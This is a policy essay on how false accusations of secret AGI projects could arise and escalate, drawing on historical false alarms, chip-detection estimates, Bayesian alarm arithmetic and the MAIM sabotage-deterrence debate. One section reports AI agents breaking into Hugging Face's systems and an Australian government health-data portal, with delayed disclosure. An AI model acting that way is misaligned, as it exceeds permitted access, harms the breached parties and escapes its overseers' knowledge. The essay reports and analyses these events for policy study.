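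In February 1998, intruders broke into several hundred unclassified American military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. Some of the connections passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected for weeks that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Investigators traced the intrusions to two sixteen-year-olds in California and searched their homes on 25 February. An eighteen-year-old in Israel had been advising them.

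American officials already regarded Iraq as an enemy, so a weak trace was enough to make it the main suspect. They had a target list ready and a motive to use it, but they investigated the intrusions instead of retaliating. The intruders had done little damage, so waiting carried little risk, and the FBI could get court orders to follow the connections. No one had publicly accused Iraq, so officials had no accusation to defend. On 23 February, Iraq also signed an agreement on inspections with the UN secretary-general, which removed the immediate reason for an attack. The United States bombed Iraq that December over the inspections dispute.

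### Cause or pretext

Freiburg comes closest to a pure pretext, but it mainly affected German opinion. None of the six cases is clearly one of pure error, in which leaders act only because they believe the charge.

In the Gulf of Tonkin and Sinai cases, leaders already had reasons to act, and false reports gave them an occasion. American planners had designed the commando raids as the first stage of a campaign that could end in bombing North Vietnam, and officials had drafted a congressional resolution months before the incident. The Naval Institute's article concludes that the war would probably have happened anyway. Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy reportedly compared such incidents to streetcars, meaning another would soon come along.

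That argument is sound about the leaders' intentions, but it leaves out the people whose support they needed. Members of Congress voted for the resolution because they believed that North Vietnam had attacked American ships twice. An administration that had to wait for another incident might have received narrower powers, after a longer debate. Even if the false report did not give Johnson his aim, it probably helped him achieve it sooner and more easily. Similarly, in 2003 the charge that Iraq had weapons stocks persuaded many people who would not have supported a war for other reasons.

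The wish to act can also cause the mistake. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official in 1964, recalled that everybody was demanding the intercepts quickly and nobody wanted to allow time for analysis. According to Hanyok, officials knew that Johnson disliked uncertainty and kept their doubts to themselves. Leaders who make clear which answer they want tend to get it, and may then believe it in good faith. So a government that wanted a conflict may still have sincerely believed a false report, and its wishes may have contributed to that belief.

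### Why some of the alarms stopped

| Case | Time before the response | Contact with the accused | Cost of waiting | Existing wish to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg, 1940 | Some hours, but leaders already knew the truth | None | None | Yes, in a war | False charge; reprisals delayed for months |
| London, 1940 | One day | None | Small | Yes, in a war | Raids on both capitals |
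| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | About ten hours after the first strong doubts | Only after the strikes | Small militarily, larger politically | Yes | Air strikes and a wider war |
| Sinai, 1967 | One day before troops moved, three weeks before the war | Israel offered a visit, but the Soviet ambassador declined | Small at first, then large | Yes | War |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Minutes | None, though Norway had given notice | Possibly enormous | No | End of alert |
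| Computer intrusions, 1998 | Several weeks | None | Small | Yes, against Iraq | Criminal investigation |

Having time to check did not by itself determine the outcome. Russian commanders had a few minutes and did nothing irreversible, while Nasser had a report from his own chief of staff three weeks before the war. Time helps only if someone with authority is prepared to change the decision. In 1964, Herrick and Sharp advised waiting, but McNamara stopped checking as soon as one message seemed to support the action the administration had already prepared.

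If punishing an innocent party does 20 times as much harm as waiting a day to punish a guilty one, and that day would settle the doubt, then waiting is better whenever the chance of a false alarm is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Herrick's first message alone should have convinced Johnson's advisers that the chance was higher than that. The destroyers were safe, and the North Vietnamese bases would still have been there the next day. But reporters had learned of the supposed attack, and Johnson had publicly warned Hanoi and was facing an election, so delay carried a political risk that the military calculation leaves out. In 1998 officials could wait without looking weak because the public did not yet expect a response.

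Channels to the accused helped little in these cases, mostly because nobody used them in time. The United States could reach Hanoi through Blair Seaborn, a Canadian diplomat who had carried a message there in June 1964. He returned about a week after the air strikes with another warning, which angered North Vietnam's prime minister. Hanoi would have denied the attack if asked before the strikes, and Washington would probably not have believed the denial on its own. But the exchange would have taken a day or two, and by 6 August the intercept team on the *Maddox* had told the NSA that it had nothing to prove an attack. American commanders also failed to ask in time over the Chinese ship in 2026.

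The strongest difference between the cases that escalated and those that did not is whether the government already wanted to act. It did in the Gulf of Tonkin and Sinai cases, but not in the Norwegian rocket case. The 1998 computer intrusions are the exception, and they suggest that a hostile government can still stop if investigators control the evidence and no leader has yet made a public accusation. This is a reasonable conjecture rather than a finding, because there are so few cases and it rests partly on judgements about motive that historians still dispute.

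## Why a secret AGI project is easy to allege and hard to disprove

In 1998, investigators cleared Iraq of intrusions into Pentagon computers by tracing them to a few teenagers. A government accused of running a secret AGI project would have a harder time clearing itself, because a real project might leave few traces, so a lack of evidence would not prove innocence. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research looks harder to detect than the covert weapons programmes of the past, because only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips.

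### What an intelligence service could observe

A government looking for a hidden project would probably start with buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how large a site has to be before outsiders can find it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on a building of that size, so satellites can usually pick it out. In a test they cite, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

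Finding a data centre does not show what it is for. In the invented case, Belmark's weather centre needed a power line and a cooling plant, just as an AI data centre would. From above, a site that trains a record-breaking model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Building underground makes a site even harder to identify, since satellites and sensors may not distinguish an underground data centre from other underground construction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

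Power records are ambiguous too. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten also count 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. A developer can also generate its own electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

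Network traffic reveals even less. Chips exchange distinctive data while they train a model, but over cables inside the building. The traffic that leaves the site is modest, and a developer can cut it off altogether. A bank or an army might also isolate its network, so isolation isn't proof of a secret project.

An intelligence service could also watch people. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. Silence among AI researchers would mean much less today, because companies keep results to themselves for commercial reasons. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that an index of the industry's transparency in Stanford University's annual AI report fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

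Analysts may also treat shortages as evidence of a secret project. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a prediction that Chinese generators and transformers would take longer and longer to reach American data centres. The report TIME covered called this a sign that China was quietly diverting the parts for itself. But delivery times were already long, and a worldwide boom in data-centre construction would lengthen them whatever China did. An analyst who had accepted the prediction would count an ordinary delay as proof of diversion.

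The last source of evidence is the models that a rival releases. A model that is better than its developer's known chips seem to allow might point to hidden chips, but it might also come from better algorithms or from copying. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less than the leading American models. Its developers credited algorithmic design, among other things. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) recounts that the release surprised senior officials from two American administrations. By the time of the Stanford report, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 39 points on a public ranking, so it would win about 45% of direct comparisons. A strong Chinese model can now be explained without assuming a secret project.

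### How many chips are missing

A complete count of AI chips would at least limit how large a hidden project could be. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of the largest data centres covers only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

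The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more optimistic estimate. Its proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centres that the other side could inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks it could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would lead to many of the others. Based on Epoch's count, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips.

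The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* gives a much larger median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project before anyone tries to detect it. One commenter feared that so much computing power could simulate millions of human brains. Another replied that a secret project could pick up new algorithms but not new chips, so it would fall behind as the legal stock of chips grew, and the plan deliberately allows that growth.

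These figures count different things, so they are not a range of estimates for one quantity, but each leaves enough chips unexplained for someone to base an accusation on. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips, concludes that China is racing ahead, and begins sabotage, but China is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Chips with no known owner are even weaker evidence, because they may be in a warehouse, with a small firm that publishes nothing, or with smugglers. The accused government may know no more about them than its accuser does.

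### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly good intelligence service would raise mostly false alarms if secret projects were rare. The following numbers are illustrative because no secret AGI project is on record, so nobody can measure how often a service would detect one.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Belmark has a secret project. Arvia's intelligence service raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a project exists and in 10% of cases where there is none. Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real project, and the service would detect 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

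Now suppose an allied service with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If the two services make their mistakes independently, both will detect 32 of the 50 real projects on average, and both will raise false alarms in 9.5 of the 950 innocent cases, so two alarms are right about 77% of the time. But if the ally is only repeating what Arvia told it, the second alarm adds no evidence.

| What Arvia's government hears | Chance that Belmark has a project |
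|---|---|
| No alarm | 1% |
| One alarm, while an independent service reports nothing | 9% |
| One alarm | 30% |
| Two alarms from the same source | 30% |
| Two alarms, where the second service relies on the first one's source half the time | 41% |
| Two independent alarms | 77% |
| Three independent alarms | 96% |

Independent evidence is hard to get, and officials wrongly assumed they had it in the Gulf of Tonkin. Intelligence services can make the same mistake even when they share nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records because the two are independent. The measurements are, but Belmark's weather centre would have set off both, since any large computing site needs power and cooling. A second alarm is worth much more if it comes from a source that would not mistake a weather centre for an AGI project, such as an engineer who works there.

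The false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate here. If Arvia's service caught every real project but still raised false alarms 10% of the time, a single alarm would be right 34% of the time instead of 30%. If it kept missing a fifth of projects but cut its false alarms to 1%, a single alarm would be right 81% of the time. The false-alarm rate may rise, however, because AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise, according to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website. If that doubled the rate to 20%, a single alarm would be right 17% of the time.

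Repeated searches also make a false alarm more likely. An intelligence service that reviews an innocent country ten times, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 65% chance of raising at least one. A government that hears about one alarm but not the nine reviews that found nothing will take the alarm too seriously.

Much also depends on the 5% starting estimate, which is a judgement about the rival's intentions, and specialists disagree about China's. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, reads Chinese policy documents as evidence of a single, state-directed project with AGI as one of its critical objectives. By contrast, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes a strategy built around long-term development. An official persuaded by the first reading might start at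 30%. A single alarm would then raise the estimate to 77%, which an official who started at 5% would reach only after two independent alarms.

Chinese analysts can find similar material in the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The report itself draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, about how the country could set up and secure such a project. None of this shows that an American project exists, but an already suspicious analyst in Beijing could reasonably start from a higher estimate that one does, and would then need less evidence to believe an alarm.

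### Proving that there is no project

Belmark's best defence would be to let inspectors in. But the inspectors would have to learn what the chips were computing, as well as how many there were, to tell a weather model from a forbidden AI model. That could expose a company's code and data, or military work unrelated to AGI. Huxiu notes that inspectors and satellites can count nuclear warheads one by one, whereas AI companies cite trade secrets and refuse to open their core code. Arnold adds that monitoring a rival's progress can come close to stealing its methods. A developer with a real technical lead therefore has the most to lose from an inspection, even if it has broken no rule.

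Engineers may eventually solve part of this problem. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a serious effort could let the two sides check AI work in data centres within a few years, without exposing its content. They would have to install special hardware in the data centres and build another data centre, verified by both sides, to run the checks. These checks would not help a government that had to answer an accusation this month. They would also cover only the data centres that the parties had declared, whereas an accusation of a secret project concerns an undeclared one.

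A search for undeclared sites has no clear point at which it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections, suppliers' records, aerial images and news reports as ways to find them. None of these would easily detect underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centres, or training that a developer spreads over many small sites. But a widely scattered project would need many accomplices, and some of them might talk, so a long period without defectors would be some evidence that an accused government is honest.

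A clean inspection only partly reduces suspicion. Suppose that Arvia puts the chance of a project at 30% after one alarm, and thinks that any project would have a 60% chance of being at the suspected site. Inspectors visit and find a weather centre. Belmark has given up its secrets, but the chance of a project somewhere in the country only falls to about 15%, nearly three times what it was before the alarm.

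Even a lack of evidence would not sway some accusers. Webster, an analyst of China and Russia, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge, heavily guarded military complex in south-west Beijing could hide an AGI data centre. The site shows signs of underground construction, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and that the complex probably does serve as a command centre, but adds that a government committed to a covert project would try to conceal any evidence.

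That is true, but it cannot make up for the missing evidence. If a project would sometimes leave traces, finding none makes a project less likely, as in the first row of the table, where the chance falls from 5% to about 1%. If a project would never leave traces, finding none changes nothing, and the suspicion rests only on the analyst's starting estimate. China could hardly refute Webster's suggestion anyway, because doing so would require opening a military command centre to foreigners.

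An accuser may also stand to gain from the claim. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), the magazine said he wanted government funding. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the claim a sales pitch. The report is an allegation about a private meeting. If it is accurate, the charge went no further because officials checked it, and the public did not hear about it for nine years.

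### When ordinary AI work becomes a violation

Even with full access, inspectors would need a rule to apply. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would violate two of the proposals, but the other two would allow it with a licence.

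These limits cap computing, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing that dangerous capabilities require, so an agreement would have to lower its limit over time. A site that inspectors cleared one year could be large enough for a violation the next year without adding chips.

MAIM, the proposal to deter aggressive bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, sets no numerical threshold for what counts as one, so each government would have to decide for itself. All the major American AI companies have said that their goal is AGI or superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field), so an accusation against them would have to be about their progress or what they meant to do with the result. Arnold recommends clear thresholds for action, but rivals who disagreed about the threshold could look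 at the same data centre and each sincerely believe that the other was wrong.

### The charges of copying American models

The main American charges against Chinese AI developers in 2026 concerned distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of a more capable one. Early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling their models on a large scale. The White House followed in April with a memo from its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 23 April 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

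On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a more detailed joint advisory. It named six Chinese companies and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*. The alleged copying had gone on "since at least late 2024", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), so some of it was more than a year and a half old.

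Two Chinese ministries answered within a day. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop making false accusations. The commerce ministry called the charge baseless, but most of its reply defended distillation as a common and neutral technique. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry argued that American developers had themselves distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

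The commerce ministry's argument is mostly about whether anyone broke a rule. The advisory said that the companies had violated the American firms' terms of use, but China and the United States have no agreement that forbids distillation. The rule was also unsettled in the dispute over the alleged Chinese nuclear test. Outsiders cannot easily settle the facts either, because much of the evidence is in the American companies' records, so the denials do not disprove the charge. Nor does the charge show that the Chinese government was involved. The advisory uses the word "likely" when it moves from what the companies did to what the government knew, which is the weakest part of the attribution.

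The charge that Chinese labs copy American models also weakens the case for suspecting a secret AGI project. If Chinese models are good because they learned from American ones, their quality is not evidence of hidden chips. On the day of the advisory, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. If an American government later accused China of secretly taking the lead, it would have to explain what had changed.

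The two governments kept talking after the charges, and later that month they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. But the United States had only made an accusation, and the commerce ministry's countermeasures depended on further action.

### Sincere denials that are wrong

In the earlier example, Belmark's leaders knew they had no secret project. Two incidents in 2026 show why a government might not know whether its own companies have one.

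On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems but did not say whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during a test, according to Geo News (2026). Huxiu dates the activity to 8–13 July, so it ended eight days before OpenAI's announcement. If the victim had been a Chinese company that complained to Washington in the meantime, American officials could have sincerely denied any involvement.

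The second delay was much longer, about three months. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for health data in June 2026, a breach that VOA also mentions, but Canberra received no report of it until September. If Australian officials had noticed the access in July, with no sign of who was behind it, they might well have suspected a hostile state first, as American officials did in 1998.

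So an AI developer can commit a violation that its own government does not know about, and the government's denial can therefore be sincere but wrong. This is an inference from two break-ins, neither of which was a secret AGI project or covered by an agreement between states. A project that needed hundreds of megawatts would be hard to hide from the government that supplied the power. A training run that slightly exceeded a limit, or forbidden research on a few thousand chips at a site the government had already approved, would be easier to miss. These smaller violations will matter more if the amount of computing required keeps falling.

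Even proof that a government's denial is sincere would not clear the country, because a company could be running a project without the leaders' knowledge. Suppose that companies would run one in four secret projects this way. Arvia then intercepts a private conversation in which Belmark's leaders say they have no project, and it is sure the conversation is genuine. If a single alarm had raised the chance of a project to 30%, the conversation would lower it to about 10%, still twice what it was before the alarm. The discovery of a real project could also mislead Arvia, because its officials would probably take the earlier denial for a lie even if it was sincere.

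American officials might find it especially hard to believe that the Chinese government did not know about a violation. Arnold points out that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked. They may still not report everything they do, and a manager who had broken a limit would have good reason to keep quiet. But an accuser who assumed that Beijing always knows would treat any violation by a Chinese company as a decision by the Chinese state.

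Both governments could learn more about their companies' work by requiring them to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that each would first need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Huxiu notes that there is no list of incidents that both sides accept and no outside body that could check a company's account. Until both exist, officials who deny a charge can speak for their own ministries but have to rely on what their companies tell them about everything else.

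## How sabotage over a falsely alleged AGI project could escalate

A government that doubts a rival's denial can keep watching, ask for an inspection or attack the suspected project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the threat of attack can deter rivals, and named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their argument depends on whether governments can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

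### The sabotage ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals will therefore disable the project rather than wait, and a government that expects this has little reason to race for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this standoff and that it needs no treaty. They expect it to delay superintelligence for a time but do not want it to last for decades.

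Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their devices, spying on their buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
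| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres at once, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because hackers and insiders can do enough damage. Arvia's malicious code in Belmark's cooling system would count as overt sabotage.

A state can expect rivals to disable its AGI project if any one of them believes, even mistakenly, that the project poses an unacceptable risk. Such a mistake becomes more likely as more rivals watch. If three rivals each had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly reaching that belief, an innocent state would have about a 14% chance per year of becoming a target.

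Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack on a data centre and escalates needlessly. They also want governments to put large data centres far from cities and agree not to bury or fortify them, because even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. The precedent for such an agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Finally, they want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spying and don't attack a data centre that only serves consumers.

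Most of these safeguards limit the damage from an attack or prevent the victim from misreading it. Only inspections check whether the allegation is true. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a large hidden site.

### Six steps from accusation to collapse

An escalation spiral over a nonexistent AGI project would require six steps. None of these steps has happened over an AGI project, so the evidence for them comes from other fields.

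| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A power sabotages a rival without proof | Good for covert sabotage, weak for open attacks on a strong rival |
| It acts before checking, for fear of being too late | Mostly conjecture |
| The accused works out who did it | Mixed |
| The accused sees aggression | Good in general theory, untested for AI |
| The accused hides and speeds up its own work | One disputed precedent |
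| Other powers conclude that restraint no longer protects them | Mostly conjecture |

If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, about 12% of false accusations would end in collapse. Cutting the chance of any one step to 20% would reduce that to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a policy needs to block only one step, and that a chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely overall.

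### Sabotage without proof

Several kinds of evidence suggest that governments would act on a strong suspicion. Rational states may attack without certainty in the models of Baliga and colleagues and of Debs and Monteiro. The participants in Bonn punished more often when the evidence was poorer. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to continuing American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

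However, Iran is much weaker than the United States, just as Iraq was weaker than the countries that attacked it over doubtful charges. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, even though the programme was real and China could not yet strike back with nuclear weapons, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Today's nuclear powers would have much stronger reasons for caution before acting against each other on a false accusation.

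Hendrycks and Khoja report that the critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and separately David Abecassis, doubt that governments have enough foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI developers, and cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. Their reply is convincing about preparation, but an attack also needs an order from a leader who accepts the risk, and leaders will give that order more readily if they expect nobody to trace the damage.

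### Acting before checking

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned that states might sabotage a project too early because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Arnold similarly argued that governments with little view of a rival's work may miss a sudden advance. Both worries depend on how quickly a lead could become decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Abecassis argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months to years.

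To see how much this disagreement matters, suppose Arvia suspects a project in Belmark and can settle the question with a check that takes a month. As in the earlier example, Arvia loses 100 points if a project succeeds, 30 if it stops one with bombers and 10 if it stops one with sabotage. If it attacks now, it loses the 30 or 10 points whether or not there is a project. If it waits and there is no project, it loses nothing. If there is one, Arvia loses 100 points if the project succeeds during the month, and otherwise attacks at the end of it.

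Suppose a real project has a 60% chance of succeeding within the month and Arvia would use sabotage. If the project exists, Arvia loses an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 points by waiting. Acting at once is therefore better only if the chance that the project exists is above 10/64, or about 16%. The table gives the threshold for the other cases.

| Cost of attacking | 10% chance of success within the month | 60% chance of success within the month |
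|---|---|---|
| 30 points (bombers) | 81% | 42% |
| 10 points (sabotage) | 53% | 16% |

In the earlier calculation of how often alarms are right, a single alarm meant a 30% chance that a project existed. At those odds, Arvia would sabotage before checking only if the sabotage itself had little downside and the project was fast. Even then, it would do better to check first if it expected an innocent Belmark to retaliate with damage worth more than about 13 points.

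The best objection to this step comes from the case for MAIM itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can protect a huge AI project against a determined state. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach the machines. If they are right, Arvia could sabotage the project next month almost as easily as today, so waiting is dangerous only if the project might succeed in the meantime.

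Wildeford and Delaney also question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, because they think the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Nobody has seen this happen, so the fear of acting too late rests on a forecast, but an official who believed the forecast would still feel pressure to act.

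### Who broke the machines

Belmark has to recognise the damage as sabotage before it can retaliate, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend methods that would make this difficult. Training runs are partly random and their outcomes are hard to predict, so a hacker who corrupts data or disturbs the software can make the damage look like bad luck.

Wildeford and Delaney consider the difficulty of attribution a weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if no one can trace the attack to the saboteur. But the saboteur still has to judge correctly whether the target has a forbidden project, and a mistake is harder to correct after an untraceable attack because the victim doesn't know whom to ask for an explanation.

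Secrecy can also cause false alarms about sabotage. Suppose one in five large training runs fails badly for ordinary reasons, and nine in ten sabotaged runs do. Belmark's leaders at first think there is a 5% chance that Arvia is sabotaging a particular run. If the run fails, Bayes' rule raises their estimate to 19%. After Arvia publicly accuses Belmark of running a secret AGI project, Belmark's leaders start from 50% instead, and a failed run raises their estimate to 82%.

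Belmark may then retaliate for sabotage that never happened. Arvia's leaders, knowing they did nothing, would see an unprovoked attack by a state they already suspect. A false accusation could therefore start a spiral before anyone had carried out a real punishment. This is more likely when a clear public ladder is combined with a habit of covert sabotage than with either alone, because every government knows from the ladder what to look for, and covert sabotage looks like ordinary faults.

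### How the accused reads the attack

Rehman and colleagues described the threat to sabotage AI development as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because a state that pursues total dominance through superintelligence is itself acting coercively, and that pursuit can count as an act of war. Their answer holds only if the target was pursuing dominance. If Belmark was forecasting the weather, Arvia's attack was coercive and was not self-defence.

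An announced ladder might still limit Belmark's reply. Its leaders could recognise the damage as the declared penalty for a secret project, infer that Arvia had made a mistake, and expect the attacks to stop short of bombing. However, the ladder shows only which acts Arvia threatened to carry out, not whether Arvia believed the charge, so Belmark could still suspect that the charge was a pretext.

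Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if governments fail to agree on what is unacceptable, a rival can learn from an early escalation that it has crossed a line. A guilty government could respond by stopping its project, but an innocent one has no project to stop, so it may guess which of its lawful activities Arvia objects to, or conclude that no concession would help.

They also accept that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect this to change as security officials come to understand the dangers. If it does not change soon, even a guilty government might see sabotage as aggression. Jervis's work on how states judge one another broadly supports this step. The evidence is stronger than for most of the other steps, but it concerns armies and armaments rather than AI.

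### An accusation that comes true

Belmark's leaders may now decide that open compliance made them an easy target. They could move AI work to undisclosed sites, stop publishing research and train larger models before the next attack. Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the Osirak raid is the closest precedent, and historians still dispute how much the raid contributed to it.

A country may not be able to hide its AI projects and speed them up at the same time. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting projects against sabotage would take so much time and effort that a country would become less competitive. Belmark could not quickly move its largest training runs underground. If it tried, it would probably fall behind and so be less dangerous to Arvia for some years.

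But the accusation can become true on a smaller scale. Belmark could spread forbidden research over several sites with a few thousand chips each, while running its visible data centres above the agreed limit. Both would be violations that would not have happened without the false accusation. A government that believed it was about to lose more data centres would also have a reason to use them while it could.

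Arvia then has to interpret what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its development and ignores demands for transparency and negotiation, even after milder attacks, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider further steps. This advice is reasonable if the rival really is trying to dominate, but if the rival was wrongly accused, following it would lead Arvia to treat the effects of the false accusation as proof that the accusation was true.

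Their test also requires that the rival refuse transparency, so an innocent state could in principle clear itself by letting inspectors in. An attack makes this harder, because even an innocent government will then be more afraid to show an enemy where its sites are. The test therefore distinguishes guilty from innocent states better if the accuser offers an inspection before sabotaging anything.

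### What other powers would conclude

Other governments would also have to decide whether restraint was still worthwhile. Some might conclude, as North Korea did from the Iraq war, that inspections would not protect them.

Probably few countries would act on this. Few could build AGI by themselves, so most have no AGI project to restrain. They also have no general treaty to leave, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as arising without one. Some governments would believe the accuser, particularly its allies and those that depend on its chips. This step is most plausible for a country that is close to the frontier and has kept to a limit mainly because it expected its rivals to leave it alone.

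Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nation with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A feud that drove American and Chinese work into hiding would reduce that hope. This adds one conjecture to another, but it suggests that a spiral between two powers could endanger a third that had accused nobody.

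### Whether an open race would be safer

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that belong to any race for superintelligence. Even without MAIM, they argue, governments would see little of each other's work, and sudden advances could provoke early or mistaken attacks. They consider escalation unavoidable if rivals are rational and do not cooperate. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because, without verification or the threat of force, each side would keep working for fear of the other's secret project.

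They are right that abandoning MAIM would not abolish false alarms, since a government could still bomb a data centre on a mistaken suspicion. But MAIM's parts would have opposing effects. Inspections would make false alarms rarer, and the ladder might keep replies smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects, which makes sabotage easier. In the example with a fast project, lowering the points Arvia lost by attacking from 30 to 10 reduced the evidence it needed from 42% to 16%.

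Attack tools are likely to arrive before inspections, because an intelligence agency can develop attacks alone and in secret, whereas inspections need the rival's consent. Until inspections are in place, a state could easily punish a suspected violation without being able to check whether it had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja make the serious counterargument that states will not rush to adopt verification without a strong cause, and that fear of sabotage would provide one. They describe deterrence as a realistic route from spying to inspections. Whether that route is safe depends on how long the period before inspections lasts and how many false alarms occur during it.

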